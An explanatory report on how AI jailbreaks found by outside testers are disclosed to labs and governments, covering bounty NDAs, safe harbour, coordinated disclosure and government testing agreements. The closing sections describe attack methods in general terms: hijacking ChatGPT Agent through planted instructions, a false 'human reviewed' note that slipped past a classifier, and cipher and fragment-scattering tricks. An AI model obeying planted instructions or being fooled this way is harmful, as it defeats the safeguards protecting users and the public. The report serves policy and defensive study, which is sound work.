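# Reporting AI jailbreaks to governments: outside testers, disclosure rules and trust between testers and labs

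## Outside testers, jailbreaks and the rules for disclosing flaws

An AI jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its maker's safeguards against giving harmful help. The companies that develop and release the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs. They search for jailbreaks themselves, but outsiders also find them, including paid contractors, government institutes, business partners, customers and independent researchers. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell. The lab can change the model. A government can't, but it may be able to warn others or restrict the model's sale. Other labs may have the same weakness and not know it. The order in which these parties are told matters, because some of the actions they can take are hard to undo.

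Security researchers and companies took about three decades to settle most of the rules for disclosing flaws in ordinary software, and they roughly agreed that the maker should be told first and the public later. Disclosing flaws in AI models became a political question in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. A tip about a jailbreak, reportedly from Amazon and other technology companies, prompted the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

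### Safeguards and the ways past them

Labs build their safeguards in layers. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Access limits reserve the strongest models or features for customers the lab has vetted, and monitoring lets staff spot misuse and close accounts. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran into several of these layers when they tested four chatbots in spring 2026. The chatbots refused requests, answers disappeared and accounts were cut off, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

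Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's threat-intelligence team, which defines a jailbreak as a technique that makes safeguards fail and adds that the consequences depend on what those safeguards were meant to prevent. Tricks that get a chatbot to swear or to explain nerve agents are both jailbreaks, so testers also ask how much a technique unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, such as writing attack code for one type of software flaw, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours with a single technique.

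Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary a little. Xander Davies's team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests labs' safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, he stresses that a universal jailbreak gets a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, "like a recipe". Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) is looser, requiring only that the technique work consistently across multiple harmful queries. Both definitions assume that someone building a weapon needs a long series of correct answers and gets little from a trick that works once.

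Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both test models from outside the labs, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that a narrow jailbreak is still dangerous if it targets a high-risk field. They also report that universal jailbreaks are not rare. Research by one of the two men found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

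### What binds an outside tester

The agreements testers sign mostly determine what they may disclose and to whom. A lab that hires a contractor to attack a model before release normally requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the tester to share findings without the lab's consent. Most labs' bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks, also require one.

Government institutes usually work by agreement with the lab. Examples are UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. The lab gives them access, sometimes before release, and the two sides agree on what happens to the results. Davies says his team has worked with most of the leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A government body can also test a publicly available product without an agreement, as GAO did in its covert tests.

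A business partner has a commercial contract, and what it may disclose depends heavily on the wording. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations, including Amazon, its strongest models for defensive security work. Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms, and partners may now share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026), which cites a Reuters story. These findings were chiefly flaws that partners had found in other software with the model's help, and a flaw in the model itself is more awkward for the lab.

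Independent researchers have agreed only to the terms of use that every customer accepts, so they can speak to anyone. But probing a model for harmful output breaks the labs' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. In software, a company can offer testers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that such promises clearly protect jailbreakers, because labs often exclude jailbreaks from the security channels the promises apply to. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for instance, covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's information systems, and the company has a separate public form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats.

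### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling the maker of a flawed product first, allowing an agreed time for a fix, and then publishing. Much of the method comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has brokered reports between finders and makers since 1988. In CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) the process boils down to a finder who keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". When CERT/CC handles a case, it goes like this:

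1. Private report. The finder writes to the maker, or to CERT/CC if they want help.
2. Confirmation. CERT/CC checks the report and may decline it, for low severity or simply for want of staff. If it accepts, it contacts the maker. CERT/CC asks whether the flaw is real, whether a recent release already deals with it, and when a fix might be ready.
3. Embargo. The flaw stays out of public view for an agreed period, typically 45 days from the first attempt to reach the maker.
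4. Fix. The maker develops and tests a patch. CERT/CC helps where needed, and alerts other companies that build on the product, if possible handing them the patch before the public hears of the flaw.
5. Advisory. Maker and finder see a draft one or two weeks ahead. On the agreed day CERT/CC, the maker and often the finder publish what the flaw is and how to get the patch.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if the flaw is being actively exploited, or later if fixing it means changing an industry standard. CERT/CC justifies this policy by its experience that finders without a responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public to make the maker act. CERT/CC decides what appears under its own name, but the finder owns the information and may disclose it at any time.

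Other deadlines are in use. The labs also report flaws themselves, because their models now find them in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day limit for flaws reported before January 2027. After that, it aims for 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't respond for 15 days, Anthropic goes to an outside coordinator. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) serves the same purpose.

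In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a guide for makers with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), advises makers to offer safe harbour and avoid blanket NDAs. It also warns that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and a secret is more likely to leak when more people share it.

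Software makers rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method that scores them from 0 to 10. According to CISA, CVSS estimates a flaw's potential technical impact and how likely someone is to exploit it. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks only in July 2026.

### Telling a government before a fix exists

The norm for disclosing software flaws includes no general rule that governments should be told early. Before publication, CERT/CC shares a flaw with people it trusts who can contribute to the solution. It lists makers, community experts, "sponsors", and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk, but not governments as such. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for disclosure, assigns roles to vendors, reporters, coordinators and users, but gives governments no role of their own (ISO, 2020).

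A government agency can, however, be a coordinator, as CISA is. In an older web edition of its guide, CERT/CC recommends that makers give coordinators advance notice of major flaws, so that accurate instructions are ready on the day of the patch. With Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws that became public in 2018, notice came too late, and coordinators had to rush, at the risk of giving bad advice. According to a Register headline that CERT/CC cites, Intel had left governments out because they could not help with the fix. CERT/CC and Intel disagreed about timing, but both assumed that the reason to tell an agency early is that it can help to repair the flaw or protect the people who use the product.

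The debate over this was most open in 2023, when the European Union was drafting its Cyber Resilience Act. The draft required makers to tell government agencies about a flaw within 24 hours of its exploitation, whether or not it had been patched. In EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), a group of civil-society organisations objected that dozens of agencies would hold a live database of unfixed flaws. They asked that makers get time to fix flaws before reporting them (90 days is typical) and that agencies be banned from using the reports for espionage or attack. Security experts made a similar case that October in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They wanted makers to notify agencies only after a mitigation was public, and within 72 hours of its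 publication. They also feared that makers would become less welcoming to researchers if every report led to many government notifications.

The EU kept the 24-hour deadline for an early warning, which since 11 September 2026 has run from when a maker learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. A full notification is due within three days, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. This is an exception to the old custom, but it applies only to makers, not to the people who find flaws, and only once an attack is under way.

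In the United States, an exemption for flaws reported to CISA partly addresses the worry about espionage. Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a flaw they know of or keep it for their own use. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, flaws reported to CISA through coordinated disclosure are exempt from that process.

None of this forbids a finder from going to a government first. CERT/CC describes its guide as advice based on experience, not a standard, and a finder who has signed no agreement can write to anyone.

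### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

CERT/CC saw early that the disclosure method would be hard to apply to AI. It once published a note on a weakness shared by all classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model to its data, and then could not work out whom to notify. The inventors of gradient descent had not deployed any classifiers, and nobody had a list of the companies that had. CERT/CC concluded that the assumption that the maker is best placed to fix a flaw may not hold for at least some problems in AI. A jailbroken model does have an identifiable maker, but jailbreaks differ from ordinary software flaws in other ways.

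The largest difference between jailbreaks and software flaws is that jailbreaks often have no complete fix. A patch can close a particular hole in a program, but a lab that blocks one way of phrasing a request leaves countless others open. Davies reported that every leading model UK AISI had tested by December 2025 could still be jailbroken, though the effort required varied widely, with about five hours needed for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

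Not every software flaw gets patched either. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Labs have an advantage over software makers, because a change to a model on the lab's own servers reaches every user at once, while a software patch only protects people who install it. But an embargo needs an end point, which in software is the patch or the deadline. With a jailbreak, the lab may have a first block in place within days and still be unable to say that the problem is solved.

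A technique may also work on several labs' models, so a finder who tells only one lab and then waits leaves the others exposed. In April 2025 CERT/CC issued an advisory on two jailbreaks that affected AI services from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (The Hacker News, *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks*, 2025). Software flaws can also affect several vendors, and ISO (2018) calls coordination especially important in those cases.

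Severity is also harder to judge. An engineer can assess a software flaw largely from the product and the damage an attacker could do through it. The severity of a jailbreak depends on its capability gain, meaning how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and models already allow. More than 100 security experts and technology executives raised this point in an open letter after the export controls of June 2026. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws, but so were others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, according to The Decoder. The signatories included defenders who wanted their tools back, so the comparison should be checked, though their interest alone is no reason to dismiss it. Capability gain also shrinks with time. A jailbreak that matters in June may be trivial by December if a model that anyone can download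 does the same thing by then without a jailbreak.

Fixing a jailbreak can also block legitimate use, whereas fixing a software bug rarely removes anything customers want. A defender who asks a model to find the weak spot in a piece of code sends much the same request as an attacker, so a stricter classifier will block both. Security professionals had already called some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model overkill on the day it launched.

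Given such difficulties, Google holds that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, a single report is very useful, since the lab can train its classifier on the reported prompts and block similar ones too. Davies's figures lend this some support. The time his team needed to break certain models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and he credits engineering investment, not smarter models. Reporting can therefore help, but the reply answers the other difficulties less well. Blocking one class leaves others open, and the more broadly a lab defines the class, the more legitimate requests it blocks.

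### One finding, three orders of reporting

In a hypothetical case, a researcher with an ordinary customer account discovers a narrow jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that makes Lab A's newest model write working attack code for one common type of software flaw. She tries it on Lab B's model, and it works there too.

Suppose the researcher writes only to Lab A. That evening, only Lab A can act. Its staff can reproduce the result, search their logs for other accounts that use the same phrasing, retrain the classifier, or switch off a feature while they work. Lab B doesn't know it is exposed, and no government knows there is anything to ask about. The researcher keeps some leverage, which she may need, because she can still turn to Lab B, CERT/CC or the public if Lab A doesn't respond. Futurism reported that when the researchers Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned leading labs about a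 universal jailbreak, some never answered and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes. Even if Lab A does answer, it grades the finding itself and has a commercial reason to grade it low.

If she writes only to a government, nobody who reads her message can repair the model, and what they can do depends on their office. A testing institute can reproduce the jailbreak and measure the capability gain. A coordinator such as CISA can pass the report to both labs and propose a timetable, and the case then proceeds much as it would have otherwise, but a few days later. An office with power over exports can restrict Lab A's model before Lab A has seen the evidence. An intelligence agency could keep the technique for its own use.

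The office could also withhold the report. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of several AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Company representatives attended, but the institute never published the finished report, and people familiar with the matter blamed politics, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

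She could instead send the same message to Lab A and the institute on Monday. Lab A starts on a fix while the institute checks the finding, and by Tuesday the institute can alert Lab B. Lab A can no longer suppress the report. But the two recipients might disagree about how serious the finding is. Lab A's staff might call it minor because an older model writes the same code without any jailbreak, while officials might call it serious because a product on sale worldwide is producing attack code. Unless everyone agreed beforehand on what the government may do during the embargo, officials can act on their own assessment while Lab A is still testing its classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour telling labs and governments at the same time, but through an independent body that would grade the finding and hold all sides to a limited embargo. Without such a body, the researcher has to negotiate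 those terms herself with two recipients, both more powerful than she is.

She could choose among the three because she had agreed to nothing beyond the terms of use. A contractor under an NDA would need Lab A's consent before telling anyone else, and a business partner would have to check its contract. If a government institute had found the flaw, the government would have known before the lab did.

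## 2024 to mid-2026: what labs let outside testers report

The researcher in that example would have broken both labs' terms of use before she wrote to anyone. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. Most, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited the kind of research that finds jailbreaks. A company that noticed such research could close the tester's account without giving a reason, or sue.

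Over the next two years Anthropic and OpenAI began to pay selected outsiders for certain jailbreaks, on condition that they told no one else about them. Google, Meta and xAI left jailbreaks out of their bounty programmes. Testers who wanted to remain free to tell others could therefore struggle to find someone at the lab who would listen.

### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check them. They describe only one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper. After he reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company suspended him repeatedly and without warning. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an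 appeals process.

The authors worried more about what researchers did to stay out of trouble. Some might pick milder problems to study. Others shared findings only with close colleagues, or published late. Researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and had little idea whether it would answer. Knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its access programmes. All of this comes from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors admit that the sample leaves out anyone too worried to start.

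The fear of a lawsuit had some basis in US law. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who gets into a computer system without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. How these laws apply to tricking a chatbot is complicated. The closest AI case that Longpre and colleagues cite is a copyright suit in which OpenAI, the defendant, accused the New York Times of hacking its model. It did not involve a safety tester.

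The authors asked labs for two promises:

- Legal safe harbour. The lab won't sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy, and it waives any terms of use that stand in the way.
- Technical safe harbour. The lab tries not to penalise such researchers' accounts, hears appeals, and restores accounts it wrongly closed.

In return, the tester stays within the systems the lab has listed, reports flaws promptly, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

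Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for ordinary security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts, but both reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this could let the companies punish researchers for unwelcome findings. They suggested that universities and non-profits vet researchers instead, and give them access keys that the lab could trace back to the institution.

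Attackers could claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well because it protects people according to what they did, so someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would lose the protection. Protecting testers' accounts is harder, because a lab's staff have to tell a tester from an attacker while the requests are still coming in, and the two may type the same words. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and proposes either vetting testers in advance or letting them appeal afterwards. It also notes that a lab can only promise not to bring a civil suit and can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

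After reading a draft of the proposal, and before it came out, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

Their model wording requires a tester to keep the details confidential during the 90 days, but it doesn't specify whether a private report to a government would break that rule, a question that became important later.

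### A common report form

A safe harbour protects the tester, but it doesn't get her report to other labs with the same flaw. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that people were reporting AI harms ad hoc and that AI needed its own version of coordinated disclosure. Longpre and others took up this argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which built on a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton.

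HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for Anthropic and others, employs two of the paper's co-authors. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets summarise the paper's argument that a lab's own staff miss flaws outsiders would catch, that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection deter those outsiders, and that flaws carry over from one company's system to another's. The paper therefore called for a standard report form, clear rules of engagement with a safe harbour, and a central hub to collect flaw reports and share them across organisations. HackerOne has an interest in the outcome because it sells services of this kind, but CERT/CC's advisory of April 2025 supports the claim that flaws carry over between systems.

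A working form for reporting AI flaws followed in 2026 with *FLARE-AI*. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Someone whose finding affected several labs had to fill in a different form for each, and *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that labs passed reports on to competitors.

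The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report, or send it in one go to any of dozens of labs, security agencies and databases.

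CERT/CC is one of the recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, its experts review each report and, if it warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This comes close to the hub the 2025 paper called for. A tester can use the form to tell a second lab or a government agency with little extra work, but using it doesn't release her from an NDA. The form didn't launch until 1 July 2026, and *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledges that only a few organisations were receiving reports through it at launch.

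### Bounties and their NDAs

Meanwhile, labs had been expanding their bounty programs, which they could run on their own terms. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as chemical and biological weapons. It raised the top reward to $25,000 for a follow-up program the next year, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

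Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, sets out the terms in force when the US government stepped in. The programme is open all year and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anyone may apply, but Anthropic chooses whom to admit. It gives participants a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a version of its latest model with the classifiers switched on. To earn an award, a jailbreak must draw out detailed, accurate answers to those questions. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric and decides the award at its sole discretion.

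Participants must sign an NDA. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent. They must also keep the test questions and classifier details confidential. Anthropic may share or publish what they submit for its research and related purposes, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

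OpenAI was slower to pay for jailbreaks. In July 2024 it said on its bounty page at Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne, that model safety issues don't suit a bounty because they aren't separate bugs that someone can fix directly. A year later it made an exception for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester to get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten dangerous questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several. OpenAI invited some testers and chose others from applications. Its terms covered disclosure in one sentence: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

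OpenAI (2025) used the same sentence in August for a GPT-5 bounty, which gave testers three weeks to apply. The sentence appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testers still have to sign an NDA.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) also launched a public bounty for safety problems, but excluded jailbreaks. Its examples of excluded jailbreaks are trivial, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find. OpenAI decides case by case whether to consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy.

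Neither company's biology bounty covered jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic opened a separate programme for those, without an NDA, only after the export controls of June 2026.

Neither lab's published bounty terms include an exception for governments or other labs. Under Anthropic's wording, both count as outsiders, so a participant who finds that a jailbreak also works on OpenAI's model needs Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI. OpenAI's wording covers all "findings", so it appears to have the same effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it legally ambiguous whether a tester may tell a second lab. Testers' contracts may contain exceptions that the public summaries leave out, and a lab can always give consent, but a tester who reads only the public terms would conclude that she has to ask first.

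### Labs that leave jailbreaks out

Google pays people who report flaws in its AI products, but jailbreaks don't qualify, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Under earlier rules, Google (2023) also refused to pay for harmful uses of its AI that other tools already made possible, such as getting a dangerous answer available online. This was an early version of the capability-gain test. The test is sensible, but it excludes only jailbreaks that give users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

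Another difficulty is that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when staff can't reproduce a result, they don't know whether the report is wrong or the trick works only once in a hundred attempts. OpenAI's public safety bounty handles this by requiring certain attacks on AI agents to succeed at least half the time, and the biology bounties do so by testing every submission on a fixed set of questions. Google also acknowledges that outside researchers keep asking it for a wider scope.

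Google has instead relied on the feedback tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to explain the method used to produce it. A separate form for illegal content comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

Meta limits its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, asks people to email jailbreaks to its safety team, separately from the bounty it runs on HackerOne.

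The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades labs on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks but scored as well as two labs that do, so the grade evidently covers too much to be a good measure of disclosure.

A tester who finds a jailbreak in one of these three labs' models doesn't have to sign a bounty NDA to report it. Unless some other contract binds her, she can also report it to a government or a rival lab. But without the NDA, she may have no safe harbour. Testers who sign get permission to attack the model, a chance of payment and, in Anthropic's case, free access.

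### What two testers found when they reported

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for a different system, including an independent clearinghouse, and their account should be read with that in mind. They also know the labs well. Barton-Cooper has found serious universal jailbreaks in several model families. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI before release and for public bodies such as the EU AI Office.

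In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address. He sent screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply.

xAI writes in *Trust & Safety*, "We take every report seriously," but doesn't address this case there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't establish what happened inside xAI either. Its staff may have blocked the technique without telling him, or nobody may have opened the email. He couldn't tell which, and a tester in that position has good reason to try someone else. Some labs had also not answered Fire and Rokach's warning.

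Contacts at the labs help only up to a point. Gleave's organisation can get labs to listen, but the labs dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for a fix, and don't guarantee that they will act. Both men say they had to approach people they knew to bring findings to the right team's attention. Longpre and colleagues had heard similar accounts of relying on connections two years earlier.

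Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to labs grading the reports themselves. Labs like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that one lab might give a flaw its top severity rating while another treats it as minor. This is plausible, but they give no case in which two labs graded the same jailbreak differently.

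They exaggerate when they write that a tester outside the bounties has no safe way to send a lab a jailbreak that concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a tester can at least use Anthropic's public form for biological jailbreaks.

### Embargo or permanent silence

Anthropic's only stated reason for its NDA is to protect the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI's announcements give no reason. But there is a good case for some secrecy. Anyone with an account can use a published jailbreak within a minute by pasting it into a chat window, whereas many software flaws take skill to exploit. If the subject is biological weapons, a single success could be a disaster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the lab has dealt with it. The test questions should probably stay secret permanently, since they point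 to dangerous knowledge and would make a poor test once public.

The case for secrecy still holds in part once the lab has a fix. Fixes are rarely complete, so an old prompt may help an attacker write a new one, or may still work on another company's model. That's a reason to withhold the exact prompt, perhaps for years, but a much weaker reason to hide that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the lab took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the same distinction in their proposal, which would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let the tester describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

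They also want NDAs to let testers inform governments and other affected labs. Private reports are unlikely to help attackers because they aren't published. Each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak, but other labs need to know about a flaw before they can fix it.

Anthropic already uses embargoes when it reports flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. Under the policy that takes effect in January 2027, it aims to cut its usual deadline to seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. After a patch, it generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days to give users time to install it. A jailbreak would need longer embargoes, and perhaps no set date for publishing the prompt itself, but the same staged approach could work. Anthropic usually defers to the software's maintainers on how severe a flaw is, a judgment it also claims the right to make about its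 own products.

Requiring permanent silence may also drive testers away. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, many commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that the NDA would gag testers even if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One wrote that the work was in their field but that signing was "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many capable testers stayed away. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers prefer to publish on X, where there is no embargo, so the NDA may cause some of the early publication it is supposed to prevent.

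### Why a lab might not want to answer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some labs have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and proof that the company knew of the danger helps. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak in March, an employee replies by email that it works, and an attacker uses it to hurt people in June. The victims' lawyers can show the court that email, and they would have less evidence if nobody had replied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of creating such a record could deter labs from documenting risks.

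The incentive could also lead a cautious lawyer to advise a lab to answer quickly and keep a record of the repair. An email leaves a trace even if nobody answers it, and xAI's automated reply would help prove that Barton-Cooper's message arrived. A court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that read it and tried to fix the problem.

The evidence that liability has kept labs silent is indirect. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit labs' liability for mass harm from their models, but backed away after a public outcry. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI clearly cared about liability, but that can't explain why a different company didn't answer an email six months earlier. The email could just as well have gone unanswered because nobody was checking the inbox.

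If liability does tempt labs to stay silent, sending a government a dated copy of the warning should weaken the temptation, because the lab would find it harder to claim later that it hadn't known.

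## 2024 to mid-2026: how government bodies came to receive reports

A tester who wants to send a government a copy of her warning has to find an office that will accept it. By 2025 the US and British governments were finding jailbreaks for themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let government institutes test their models. Those agreements only help the institutes' own staff. An outsider in the United States could write to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but CISA had designed its procedures for software flaws, and they don't suit jailbreaks well. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a federal clearinghouse, but it too handles software flaws.

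### The testing agreements

In late August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the US government's testing institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would get access to the labs' new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two labs, Tech Monitor reported. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute CAISI and shifted its mission towards national security and American leadership in AI standards, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

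Both labs describe the arrangement as voluntary. On 12 September 2025 each published an account of about a year's work with CAISI and UK AISI. The labs had an interest in showing that their safeguards were improving, but they also admitted a fair number of failures.

### ChatGPT Agent: two flaws fixed in a day

ChatGPT Agent is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team attacked the product itself after its release in July 2025.

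CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, with help from the agent itself. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections in the product blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent obeys them. The full attack worked about half the time.

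CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This is a poor guide to how fast a lab can deal with a jailbreak, because CAISI's attack had several steps, some of which relied on ordinary software flaws, and blocking any one step would have stopped it. OpenAI doesn't explain which step it blocked. It may have fixed the software flaws without making the agent any harder to hijack in other ways.

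### Biological safeguards: months of attack and repair

UK AISI's work with OpenAI was closer to ordinary jailbreaking. From May 2025 its testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them much more than a customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that it hadn't released
- "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed
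- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger
- the option of switching off some protections, so that they could test others separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

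UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI made engineering changes to the product in response to some, and changed its policy enforcement or retrained classifiers in response to others. Some of the problems were configuration mistakes by OpenAI that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI does not say how long any of the repairs took.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to spot and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In one simple attack, testers added a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material, and the classifier let the material through. Anthropic patched this vulnerability. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with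 ciphers, or broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer passage.

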